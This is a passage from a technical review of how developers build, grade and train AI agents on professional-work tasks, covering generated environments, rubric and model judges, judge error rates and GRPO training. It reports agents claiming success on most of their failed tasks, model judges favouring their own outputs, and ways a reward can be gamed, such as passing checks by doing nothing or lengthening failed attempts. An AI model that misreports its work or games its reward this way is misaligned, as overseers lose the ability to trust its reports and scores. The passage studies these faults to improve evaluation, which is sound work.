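WorkFactory's planner works backwards from the result the agent must produce. In one example, a buyer needs a recommendation on which of four suppliers should provide shipping cartons over three years. The planner traces the recommendation back to each supplier's total cost, and the totals back to prices, freight charges and forecast demand. It marks the prices, charges and forecasts as information to supply and the totals as work for the agent, and it records which document should contain each item. Another model then finds or writes the documents.

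An agent trying such a task might be unable to tell from one supplier's quotation whether the price included freight. A model would then repair the task by adding a freight charge of 15 cents a carton. It would be easier to drop the cost comparison or write the totals into the file, but either change would remove the work the agent was supposed to do. Zeng and colleagues therefore have a model compare every repaired task with the original plan, and they discard the task if the essential work is gone.

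To measure what each stage contributes, they built 5,000 tasks in each of three ways. When the planner specified only which files to create, 32.8% of tasks had files that contradicted each other, and 24.9% asked for a result that couldn't be derived from the material provided. Planning the individual pieces of information cut the share with underivable results to 6.9%, but the share with contradictions fell only to 25.7%. Contradictions dropped to 4.8% after agents attempted the tasks and a model repaired them. The detailed plan slightly increased the share of tasks that gave away part of the answer, from 1.9% to 3.4%, perhaps because the model writing the request copied results that the plan had marked for the agent to work out. Repair reduced this share to 0.8%.

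The improvement is large, but the same kind of automatic attempt both guided the repairs and counted the defects, so these figures all omit any fault the model cannot recognise. Only faults that prevent completion trigger a repair, so smaller errors can remain. WorkFactory's construction plan has no rubric, so its tasks are ready for imitation learning but would need a grader for reinforcement learning.

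Pan and colleagues' method comes closest to Mercor's gold outputs. A model extracts a workflow from web text, searches for public files that fit it, and writes a request and a rubric with about 15 criteria. Claude Opus 4.5 then does the task. When its result misses a criterion, a model judges whether that criterion is reasonable. If it isn't, the software revises the rubric. If it is, Claude gets one chance to revise its work. The finished deliverable serves as a reference for grading. If it was graded correctly, it is also better evidence that the task can be done than a list of explanations for failure.

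To test whether real files are worth the effort of finding them, the same team rebuilt 1,000 tasks with model-written files and trained one model on each version. Claude needed 20.4 tool calls per task with the real files and 8.0 with the model-written ones, so real documents require more searching and reading. The model trained with real files scored 43.3 on a test of professional work, against 41.4 for the one trained with model-written files. With one training run per version, that small gap could be due to chance.

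### Applications first or tasks first

Tasks in generated applications can fail because a tool is missing, as well as because information is missing. Song and colleagues write the application first. One model then sends it 100 requests, including deliberately bad ones such as deleting a file that does not exist, while another reads the code and judges whether each response was correct. Song and colleagues discard any application that passes fewer than 85% of these tests. For each scenario, a model fills the database and writes a task about the records in it, so a request to cancel an order can refer to an order that exists. The model also writes functions that check the final state.

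Wang and colleagues have a model write the tasks before it builds the environment. The model writes ten tasks for an imagined service, such as an online shop, and uses them as requirements when it designs the database, sample records and tools. It then writes code to check the outcome. If a generated component fails to run, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.

An audit by Wang and colleagues favoured their own approach, Agent World Model, which writes the task before the data, over EnvScaler, which writes it afterwards. GPT-5.1 examined 100 environments from each project and judged that bugs blocked 14.0% of Agent World Model's tasks and 57.1% of EnvScaler's. Claude Sonnet 4.5's figures were 11.5% and 46.8%. This may be because EnvScaler's tools already exist when the model writes a task, so the task can require an operation that no tool provides. Both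 judges also rated EnvScaler's sets of tools as less complete. The exact percentages should be treated with caution, because Wang and colleagues were auditing a rival project and models did the judging. Still, both judges found that more than one in ten of Agent World Model's own tasks were blocked, although the code behind them ran.

Some errors in the generated files are deliberate and should stay in. Ge and colleagues give each imaginary computer owner about a month of objectives and a few simulated colleagues, whose files the agent has to request. In one world, a financial adviser's new client sends an account summary that puts international investments at 18%, while the individual holdings add up to 16.3%. A junior colleague also sometimes confuses percentages with hundredths of a percentage point. The agent is supposed to catch both errors. A repair program that removed every contradiction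 would spoil this task, so it has to distinguish intended contradictions from accidental ones. Zeng and colleagues also make an exception for contradictions that the agent is meant to resolve.

### Experts' judgement and generators' volume

The strongest arguments for generated work are volume and price. WorkFactory covers 612 occupations, compared with three in APEX-Agents. At $200 a task, the low end of the usual range suppliers gave Barber and Denain, a set the size of WorkFactory's would cost more than $22 million. Song and colleagues spent about a dollar per application and six cents per scenario, and Wang and colleagues spent about $57 per 100 environments. Document work takes more computing. WorkFactory used an average of 11.7 million tokens per attempted task, nearly all for reading, so its price depends heavily on the model used.

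Experts have an advantage over models when the standards for good work are unwritten. A lawyer may know that a client will reject a memo that buries its conclusion, even though no document in the project says so. Models have learned many professional customs from written sources, as the penalty for claiming OSHA compliance shows, but they can also invent standards that only sound right. The adviser's simulated manager insists on extra analysis whenever a recommended portfolio changes by more than 1.5 percentage points. A consistency check cannot show whether real firms do this, because an invented rule can be consistent with the project's files when those are invented too.

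The checking model's ability also limits how well it can check tasks. When a strong model writes tasks to train a weaker one, it can usually do the work itself and detect when something is missing. Near the limit of what models can do, a failed attempt might mean that the task is hard or that it is impossible, and the model has to distinguish the two without being able to produce the answer. Human authors are most valuable for these tasks, which may be why developers still pay for them even though generated tasks cost so little.

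None of these six projects trained the same model on both expert-written and generated tasks while holding the number of tasks or the budget equal. Mercor's training run on 1,928 tasks and Zhu and colleagues' run on 20,000 both raised scores on APEX-Agents, but they used different starting models and training methods, so the results cannot show which kind of task was more useful for training. A fair comparison would keep the occupations, starting model and training method the same, and would test the results on work from outside both sets. Repeating Mercor's human check on generated work would take less effort. The fresh experts needed about 130 hours for their 96 tasks, and a similar sample from WorkGenesis or WorkFactory would give a defect rate to compare with the 10% in APEX-Agents.

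## Grading deliverables: state checks, rubrics and model judges

Builders of professional environments grade work in three main ways. They write a script that checks the final contents of files and databases, have a model judge check the deliverable against a rubric, or have a person or a model compare it with a professional's version. The choice depends mostly on the form of the answer. A short script can check a ratio that the Kenvue banker wants in a particular cell, but it cannot assess the argument in a memo on whether the shares are cheap.

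### Checking the final state

Zapier, whose software connects other companies' applications, grades its benchmark entirely by script. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes 600 public tasks set in simulated versions of 47 workplace applications. In one task, a Zoom meeting overlaps with a calendar event. The agent has to look up a priority policy in a spreadsheet, add "[RESCHEDULED]" to the title of the lower-priority meeting, and post a summary with both identifiers in one Slack channel. The calendar event takes priority because the chief technology officer is attending, even though a partner company has emailed to ask that the Zoom meeting go ahead instead.

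The script checks that the Zoom meeting has its new title and that the Slack message contains the required name and identifiers, regardless of the steps the agent took. Six more checks look for unwanted actions, such as changing a similar meeting at another time or posting in the general channel. Without them, an agent could pass by renaming every meeting. The script gives the same result every time and doesn't use the agent's own report. That matters because the three leading models that Shepard and Salimans examined claimed success in 72% to 91% of their failures.

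Scripts are weak at checking what a text means. Under the checks printed in the paper, a Slack message with the right name and identifiers passes even if it names the wrong winner. Scripts also catch only the damage their author thought of. For example, the calendar in this task contains a team meeting at 9:00, and none of the printed checks would detect the change if the agent renamed it.

A script can instead compare the whole final database with a correct copy, which catches every stray change. ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 516 customer and employee support tasks, works this way. But an agent fails this check if it makes the right decision and records it with nonstandard field values, as Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*. Shepard and Salimans reduce this risk by leaving out tasks whose success depends on free text. If a task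 calls for judgement, the agent has to record its decision as a status, a score or a choice of queue. State checks therefore suit scheduling, order processing and record-keeping, but not most memos and slide decks.

### Showing a file to a model judge

A model judge with a rubric usually grades memos and slide decks. The judge cannot open a spreadsheet directly, so software has to convert it first. Pan and colleagues turn slides, documents and PDFs into page images. They give the judge each spreadsheet both as text, with the recalculated values and formulas, and as page images. The text shows whether a value such as 36.40 comes from a formula or was typed in, which matters because a typed number won't update if the banker later changes the share price. The images show whether a chart covers the value.

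*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 tasks that involve drawings, maps, scans and charts. The judge is an agent that can run code on the deliverable and look at any page. It doesn't get the task's input files, because each criterion already states the expected value. The judge therefore doesn't have to redo the task, but it can't verify a claim that no criterion mentions.

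Pan and colleagues used an agent as the judge when they tested their model, but considered this too inefficient for training. The judge that produced the training rewards received only the converted files, so it had fewer ways to examine the work than the judge used in testing.

A rubric covers only what its author wrote down. The Kenvue rubric, for example, would pass a reply that buries the correct ratio in four paragraphs of irrelevant analysis. A criterion for brevity would fix that case, but it is hard to list in advance everything that affects how pleasant a memo is to use.

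### Comparing with a professional's work

Graders who compare deliverables can consider such qualities without a list of criteria. For GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave experts the request and reference files and asked them to rank two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a professional. The experts often considered structure, style, formatting and relevance as well as correctness. They could, for instance, penalise the black squares that appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs before the researchers changed its instructions.

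This method takes a lot of grading time. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the main results used nine per model for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons per model. It also measures quality only relative to the reference, so a deliverable can beat a poor reference and still be unusable, or lose to an excellent one and still be good enough to send. Removing the labels does not fully hide who did the work, because some models have recognisable habits, such as Grok occasionally referring to itself by name.

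Models can make the comparisons too. Zeng and colleagues tell their judge to inspect both submissions separately before comparing them, to treat a missing or corrupt file as a serious failure, and to cite evidence for each preference. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three model judges compared GDPval deliverables with expert work, and each pair of judges agreed 72% to 77% of the time. Comparison suits reports, designs and presentations that can be good in many different ways, but it would be a waste of effort for the Kenvue ratio.

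### Two ways to add up a rubric

If C is the set of criteria in a rubric and |C| is their number, the two usual scores are:

share of criteria: r = (1/|C|) × (number of criteria met)

all-or-nothing: r = 1 if every criterion in C is met, otherwise 0

Suppose the banker wants the Kenvue reply to state both inputs and name the files they came from. The rubric then has four criteria: a share price of $27.30 (c₁), diluted earnings of $0.75 a share (c₂), a ratio of 36.40 (c₃), and the names of both files (c₄). Four invented attempts would score as follows.

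| Attempt | Criteria met | Share | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a market price from memory and gives no earnings or files | None | 0 | 0 |
| Finds the share price but never opens the accounts | c₁ | 0.25 | 0 |
| Names both files but uses basic earnings of $0.76 and answers 35.92 | c₁, c₄ | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gives the right inputs and ratio but names no files | c₁, c₂, c₃ | 0.75 | 0 |

The four zeros would be useless for training, whereas the shares of criteria met rank the attempts sensibly. But if a test were scored by those shares, an agent that always made the third attempt would average 50% without ever giving the right ratio. For this reason, Mehta and colleagues trained their Corecraft model on the share of criteria met but counted a test task as passed only if the model met all of them.

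Partial credit on state checks can reward an agent for doing nothing. In the meeting task, such an agent would pass all six checks on what must not happen, which are more than half the total. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open model for office work, gives both a strict pass rate and a partial-credit score for AutomationBench, after removing credit for doing nothing. The strict pass rate is the headline figure, but it doesn't show most of the change between successive versions of a model in training.

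All-or-nothing scores can also mislead. In one task from *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday errands, an assistant picks a restaurant for a group dinner. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right place, but only 220 met all nine criteria. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name the required source files. The request asked for sources, so failing these answers is defensible. But someone who saw only the 26% pass rate could easily conclude that the agents were bad at choosing restaurants.

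### How often the APEX-Agents judge was wrong

A criterion can also fail because the judge made a mistake. Vidgen and colleagues tested their original judge, Gemini 3 Flash on a low reasoning setting, against human experts. They collected one output from each of three models on 60 tasks, 20 from each profession, with 249 criteria in total. Experts who could not see the judge's verdicts labelled all 747 pairs of output and criterion.

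| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: met | 208 | 4 |
| Experts: not met | 7 | 528 |

The judge agreed with the experts on 736 of 747 labels (98.5%). It passed 7 of the 535 criteria the experts failed (1.3%) and failed 4 of the 212 they passed (1.9%). Vidgen and colleagues advise caution when benchmark scores differ by less than one percentage point. Mercor has since revised the judge, so these figures apply to the original version.

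Small errors per criterion add up over a task. Suppose an agent answers the four-criterion Kenvue task perfectly. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it passes all four criteria is

(1 − 0.019)⁴ = 0.981⁴ ≈ 0.926.

About one perfect answer in 14 would fail. An answer that misses exactly one criterion would pass 1.2% of the time (0.013 × 0.981³). The errors therefore hurt good agents more than they help bad ones. An agent that gives perfect answers 80% of the time, and otherwise misses one criterion, would score about 74%, while one that is perfect 20% of the time would score 19.5%.

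The 1.9% error rate is based on only four mistakes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.8%. A perfect answer would pass 97% of the time at the low end of that range and 82% at the high end.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the software that extracts a workbook's contents drops a tab, the judge may fail every criterion about that tab. A second model picks which message or file to grade, and a wrong choice could affect all four criteria. Such clustering makes a perfect answer more likely to pass. It would pass 98.1% of the time if the four errors always occurred together and 92.4% of the time if no two ever did, so the figure that assumes independence is close to the worst case.

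Errors that recur across attempts do more harm. An ambiguous criterion may mislead the judge in the same way each time. That error will not average out over eight runs of the agent, and in training it will repeatedly push the model in the same wrong direction. The 747 labels cover only 249 different criteria, so they also provide less independent evidence than 747 labels on separate criteria would.

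Some evidence suggests that the judge's error rate depends on the answer being graded. When Vidgen and colleagues ran the judge on the experts' 480 gold outputs, it graded every criterion correctly. A false-fail rate of 1.9% would have produced about 37 mistakes across the roughly 1,950 criteria. This is probably because experts wrote each rubric and gold output together, so their wording matches closely. A correct answer is harder to recognise when its wording differs from the rubric's.

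Judge errors are a much bigger problem for long rubrics. Singh and colleagues' rubrics average 71 criteria, and their judge failed 2.1% of the criteria that experts had passed. If errors at that rate were independent, the judge would pass a perfect deliverable on all 71 criteria only about 22% of the time. The researchers therefore score the share of criteria met, weighting each criterion from 1 to 5 by importance.

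### Do experts agree with each other?

Experts agree closely when a rubric already specifies what counts. Singh and colleagues had three experts grade deliverables from 50 tasks against the same rubrics, and pairs of experts gave the same verdict on 99.8% of criteria. The criteria were mostly factual, such as a computed value or a required field. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts compare whole deliverables and judge which was better. Those experts agreed only 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Two graders picking winners at random would score 50%.

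Rubrics seem to shift most of the disagreement between graders from scoring answers to writing the rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people who had graded at business schools each wrote their own rubric for the same case answers, and they often gave the same answer different amounts of partial credit.

Studies of model judges report a wide range of agreement with people. Raw percentages can flatter a judge. In the APEX-Agents sample, a judge that failed everything would have agreed with the experts 72% of the time, because most criteria were unmet. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

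κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The table below includes two further studies, *LexRubric* (2026), which covers open-ended legal tasks, and *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which checked a judge on attempts from a training run. The kappa for APEX-Agents is calculated from the counts above.

| Study | Material | Judge's agreement with people | κ |
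|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues | Banking, consulting and law | 98.5% | 0.96 |
| Singh and colleagues | Visual work in nine fields | 96.2% | 0.91 |
| Koc and colleagues | Everyday errands | 89.9% | 0.75 |
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* | Reasoning tasks | 89.3% | 0.76 |
| *LexRubric* | Open-ended legal tasks | 79.4% | 0.59 |

Part of the spread comes from the last two studies using fairly small models as judges. The material matters too, because a number is easier to check than the quality of a legal argument. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes that companies base decisions only on measures with a kappa of at least 0.6 between graders, and revise the rubric if agreement is lower. The judge in *LexRubric* falls just short of that threshold.

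The kind of mistake a judge makes matters as well as the total number. Singh and colleagues' judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that experts had failed, compared with 1.3% for APEX-Agents. It was often too lenient in borderline cases, such as when a deliverable mentioned the right value but committed to a different one. Koc and colleagues' judge was more often wrong when it gave a fail than when it gave a pass. Human graders confirmed 186 of the 198 passes they reviewed, but only 64 of the 80 fails.

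False fails often occur because the work differs from the expected answer in a valid way. Singh and colleagues found that their judge sometimes required a particular wording or structure where experts accepted an equivalent. A better judge would fix this, but it wouldn't help if the rubric itself allowed only one of several sound approaches. In a memo on whether Kenvue's shares are cheap, one analyst might compare the company's valuation ratio with competitors' and another with Kenvue's own past. If the rubric requires the comparison with competitors, a judge that applies it correctly will fail the second analyst. Studies of judge accuracy rarely detect this problem because the experts usually grade against the same rubric.

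Model judges need to be checked against people even when they agree with each other. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made model judges agree more with each other but not with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested five judges on answers to cultural questions. On task quality, their agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with each other, but on two more subjective rubrics it was only 58% and 66% as high. Judges probably have similar trouble rating tone and persuasiveness in a client memo, though the study did not test professional deliverables.

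### Judges that grade their own family

Gemini 3 Flash judged the first APEX-Agents leaderboard and also topped it, one point ahead of GPT-5.2. Vidgen and colleagues checked for favouritism and found one false pass among the 84 criteria they had for Gemini 3 Flash, a rate in line with the other agents'. They acknowledge that the sample is small. One false pass in 84 is compatible with a true rate of around 6%, so the check cannot rule out a bias large enough to account for the lead.

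Precise criteria may also leave less room for model judges to favour their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this on tasks where a program can determine the right verdict. It compared how often each of twelve judges wrongly passed a failed criterion in its own outputs and in those of unrelated models. Most judges favoured their own outputs on the coding tasks. GPT-5 showed the largest bias. It was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, although its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. High average accuracy can therefore hide errors that mostly benefit one model.

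GPT-5 writes better code than most of the others, so its mistakes may be harder to spot, but a large bias remained in most of the groups when Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar difficulty. On medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about four extra points out of 100, while Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves. A panel of five judges from different families reduced the bias without removing it. Rubrics were less vulnerable than head-to-head comparison. This fits Patwardhan and colleagues' finding that their automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with experts 66% of the time overall but less often about capable OpenAI models.

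Using a judge from another company avoids part of the problem. Singh and colleagues, who work at Google, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna so as not to favour Gemini. They saw no sign that it favoured OpenAI either, since GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models tested. This is weak evidence, because Astra might have come last by a wider margin under a neutral judge. In ShellBench, the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested. GPT-6 Astra came first, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 second and Sol third, 1.1 points behind Astra. A bias of the size found on medical conversations could easily change that order.

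Human grading of a random sample can correct a test score for the judge's average error. *EnterpriseVal* proposes a standard statistical method for this. The judge grades all N outputs, people grade n of them, and the corrected score is

θ̂ = (judge's average over all N) − (average of judge minus human over the n).

A sample graded by people can be used to correct a model judge's pass rate. If the judge passes 80% of 1,000 outputs, and in a sample of 100 it passes 80 where people pass 76, the corrected estimate is 76%. Each model needs its own sample if the judge may favour some models over others. This correction is less useful for training, because the model learns from the differences between attempts, and subtracting four points from every attempt's score leaves their order unchanged. For training, the judge has to grade individual pieces of work correctly.

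## Training a model in the environment

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Most recent work on agents does this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant.

### One training step in Corecraft

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an openly available model with 357 billion weights, on 1,000 customer-support tasks from Corecraft and kept another 150 for testing. The model made 16 attempts at each training task, each attempt in a separate copy of the shop. Each attempt ended when the model gave a final response, and the reward was the share of rubric criteria that a model judge found the attempt had met. One criterion might be that the response identifies a power supply as too weak for the customer's graphics card.

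The software stores the 16 trajectories and their rewards in a buffer. A second program reads them in batches, calculates how to change the weights, and sends the new weights back to the program that runs the model, so a slightly different model attempts the next tasks. Mehta and colleagues went through the 1,000 tasks once, for a total of 16,000 attempts. The pass rate on the held-out tasks rose from about 25% to 37%.

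### Comparing attempts at the same task

A reward of 0.5 may be a good result on a hard task and a poor one on an easy task. GRPO therefore measures each reward against the others in its group. The *advantage* of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation),

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the Kenvue task with four criteria (the share price, the diluted earnings, the ratio and the names of both files).

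| Attempt | Share of criteria | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gets everything right | 1 | 1.34 | 1 | 1.73 |
| B: gives the right ratio but names no files | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C: names both files but uses basic earnings | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D: finds the share price but never opens the accounts | 0.25 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.58 |

When the reward is the share of criteria met, training makes the model more likely to act as it did in A and, to a lesser degree, B, and less likely to act as it did in C and especially D. Training somewhat reinforces B despite its omission because B scored above the group's average of 0.625. Once most attempts look like A, an attempt like B will fall below the average and get a negative advantage. When the reward is all-or-nothing, the model learns to act as it did in A and to avoid the other three equally,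 even though B has the right ratio and D did only part of the work.

The software then changes the weights to increase the following quantity, as *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) writes it out:

J_GRPO = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β D_KL.

G is the number of attempts in the group, and |yᵢ| is the number of tokens the model wrote in attempt i. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability the new model assigns to token t of attempt i, divided by the probability the model assigned to that token when it made the attempt. The software can increase the sum by making an attempt's tokens more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive, or less likely if it is negative.

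The clip limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. Suppose the model had a 10% chance of writing a particular token. With ε = 0.2, a good attempt stops pushing that chance up once it reaches 12%, and a bad attempt stops pushing it down at 8%. The last term, with strength β, penalizes moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

*Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) describes a training run with limits of 0.28 upwards and 0.20 downwards, so a good attempt could raise the 10% to as much as 12.8%. The higher upward limit lets the probability of unusual but successful choices rise further. Mehta and colleagues adapted their clipping from the same earlier method, DAPO, which aims to keep the model from settling too soon on a few ways of working. GRPO needs this variety because it learns by comparing different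 attempts.

Some developers omit parts of the formula. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did not divide by the standard deviation when it trained Composer 2. If four attempts get rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, the division gives the last one an advantage of −1.73, the same as if its reward had been 0. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that this greatly exaggerates small differences in behaviour when all the attempts are equally correct. Such differences are common in Cursor's training because the reward also includes length and coding style.

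They also removed the division by length. Dividing by length spreads the penalty for a failed attempt over all its tokens, so each token in a 50,000-token failure gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 5,000-token failure. A model can then reduce the penalty per token by making its failed attempts longer.

### A laboratory's training run

Beam is an open-weight model from the laboratory Reflection. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection first trained the model briefly to imitate trajectories from an earlier version of Beam, which taught it response formats and how to call tools. Reflection then trained it with a GRPO-style method on 10,500 graphics processors (GPUs) for four weeks. In this second phase, the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks that included mathematics, programming, web search and professional work.

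The professional tasks came mostly from finance and insurance, health care, and professional and technical services. They required deliverables such as spreadsheets, reports and presentations. A judge that can use tools opens the files in a separate container, checks calculations and sources, and scores each criterion in a weighted rubric. The software then gives a reward of 1 if the total score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Reflection chose the threshold by experiment to make training stable and effective.

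With a threshold of 0.7, for example, the four Kenvue attempts would get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Small differences in rubric scores now matter only if they cross the threshold, which makes the reward less sensitive to a single wrong verdict by the judge. The disadvantage is that the reward doesn't encourage improvement from B to A. The training run in *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* kept partial credit instead, but weighted the main criteria 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 by severity and subtracted points for specified mistakes.

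### Tasks of the right difficulty

If all the attempts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. Suppose the rewards are all-or-nothing and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of such a group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 72% | 27% |
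| 10% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 70% | 25% | 0.3% | Under 0.1% |
| 95% | 81% | 44% | 4% |

At a 2% success rate, almost three quarters of groups of 16 attempts are wasted because every attempt fails. A much smaller share of groups of 64 is wasted, but each group costs four times as much to run. Giving partial credit also reduces the waste.

These figures fit the minimum that several interviewees gave Barber and Denain: a success rate of 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One founder added that a task nobody has solved may be impossible, unless a second expert has completed it without seeing the answer. Judge errors are another reason to set a minimum. On a task with a single criterion, a judge with the error rates measured for APEX-Agents would pass 1.3% of wrong answers. If the model's true success rate were 2%, about four in ten passes would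 be false. A lone pass among 16 attempts has an advantage of 3.87, so a false one would have a large effect on training.

One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. At that rate, only 0.3% of groups of 16 attempts are uniform (all successes or all failures), so the task can still teach the model something. The upper limit more likely exists because the same computing time would achieve more on harder tasks, especially since continued training will soon push the rate higher. For groups of four, which are uniform more often, the limit also avoids wasting some computing time.

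The best mix of task difficulties changes during training. One interviewee described a set in which the model solves some tasks 30% of the time, some 5% and some never. The set includes tasks the model never solves because they can become learnable as it improves. During Beam's training, the share of competitive programming problems that the model reliably solved rose from about 10% to about 70%. Reflection introduced harder software-engineering tasks 83% of the way through the run. Cursor selected difficult tasks more often in the later stages, judging difficulty by how many turns and how much reasoning the model had needed.

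Developers also filter tasks before training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a coding set that excludes every problem another model solved in eight out of eight attempts, which left about 3,500 problems. This filter is lenient, since a problem the model solves 70% of the time has only a 6% chance of exclusion. Reflection started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million. Its staff also looked for tasks with misleading success rates. A task may look easy because the request gives away the answer, or hard because the agent cannot open a website it needs.

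### Giving credit to single steps

*Self-Credit* (2026) explains that ordinary GRPO applies the same advantage to every token the model wrote in an attempt, even if the attempt contains a hundred good steps and one mistake. In attempt C, the model found the right workbook and opened the right accounts before it wrongly chose basic earnings. Training discourages the correct steps along with the mistake.

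The other attempts partly correct this, because good steps also occur in attempts with positive advantages. The sum of the advantages of the attempts that contain a step roughly indicates how strongly training encourages that step.

| Step | Attempts | Sum with share of criteria | Sum with all-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the share price | A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 |
| Opens the accounts | A, B, C | 1.34 | 0.58 |
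| Uses diluted earnings | A, B | 1.79 | 1.15 |
| Names both files | A, C | 0.89 | 1.15 |

Finding the share price gets no net reinforcement, because every attempt did it. Partial credit reinforces using diluted earnings twice as much as naming the files, because using diluted earnings also makes the ratio right. The all-or-nothing reward reinforces the two steps equally.

The calculation assumes that a step looks the same in every attempt, which is rarely true of real work. In a long attempt, many steps occur only once in the group, so the credit or blame they get by accident isn't cancelled out. *TRACE* (2026) notes that a single final reward becomes a noisier signal as attempts grow to tens or hundreds of tool calls, and *ProCAP* (2026) calls the problem a bottleneck shared by current methods.

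*TRACE* proposes estimating credit separately for each turn. Training this way raised a small Qwen model's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, from 7.2 to 35.6. The comparison is with the model before this training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced.

Some tasks produce scores before the work is finished. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes training on machine-learning projects in which the agent repeatedly submits a solution and gets a score. The steps between two scores receive their own reward, based partly on whether the result improved. Work on a financial model or legal memo rarely produces intermediate scores. Grading each draft against a rubric could supply them but would require more judging.

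In long attempts, the agent has to summarise its earlier work to save space, and a summary can lose important information. Cursor applies the final reward to the summaries as well as the actions. If a summary leaves out an important figure and the attempt fails, training discourages that summary along with the rest of the attempt.

### Waiting for slow attempts

Some attempts take much longer than others. In Beam's training, the median attempt took about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour. About one training step in five included an attempt that lasted more than six hours. If the software waited for every attempt before updating the weights, thousands of GPUs would often sit idle because of one slow spreadsheet or test suite.

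Producing attempts usually takes more time than learning from them. In one software-engineering experiment in *PEARL* (2026), producing attempts took 81.8% of the running time, even though it had four times as many GPUs as the weight updates. The usual remedy is asynchronous training, in which some GPUs keep producing attempts while others update the model. *MOLT* (2026) reports that this made training 2.4 times as fast. *GLM-5* (2026) describes the same division of GPUs for a model trained on more than 10,000 software-engineering environments, along with other tasks.

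A drawback of asynchronous training is that the model keeps changing while an attempt is in progress. Reflection and Cursor load new weights during an attempt, so one model version may open the Kenvue accounts and a later one may do the division. In Beam's training, the tokens were on average five model versions old when used. The ratio ρ in the GRPO formula helps correct for this difference. The machine-learning training in *Sage-A1.5* ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside a set range, since they now provide little information about the current model.

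Reflection also sets a deadline for each kind of task, drops attempts that exceed it, and uses a group only if enough attempts finish. This could favour quick methods over careful ones if the deadlines are too short. In *InfiX-V1* (2026), the software instead pauses an unfinished attempt and its clock, then resumes the attempt after the weight update. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, train on one attempt per task, which avoids waiting for a group but gives up the comparison between attempts at the same task.

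### What the computing costs

A much-cited estimate puts the computing cost at $2,400 per task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, calculate it as

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts × 5 uses = $2,400.

Using the task once costs $480. The token count is a forecast from August 2025, when the average attempt was estimated at about 100,000 tokens and expected to grow fivefold in a year. The $15 is the price customers paid for output from the model Grok 4, so it measures what the GPUs could have earned, not what they cost to run. The group size comes from the training of DeepSeek-R1, and the five uses are an assumption about how often a laboratory reuses a task in research and production runs.

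The result depends heavily on the last two numbers. A lab that used groups of 16 and ran each task once, as Surge AI did with Corecraft, would spend $120 per task at the same token count and price.

Beam's training run provides a rough check on the $2,400 figure. Four weeks on 10,500 GPUs is about 7 million GPU-hours, or about 7 hours for each of the nearly one million tasks. Even at an assumed $10 per GPU-hour, each task would cost about $70. This average includes many mathematics problems that need no tools, and it leaves out earlier experiments, so a long office task could cost much more. But $2,400 looks more like the cost of the longest and most often reused tasks than a typical cost.

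Erdil and colleagues use their estimate to argue that laboratories should buy expensive tasks, because a poor $100 task would waste $2,400 of computing. Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks. The argument is much weaker if the computing costs $70 or $120, because that is less than the usual price of a task, $200 to $2,000.

### Imitation and reinforcement

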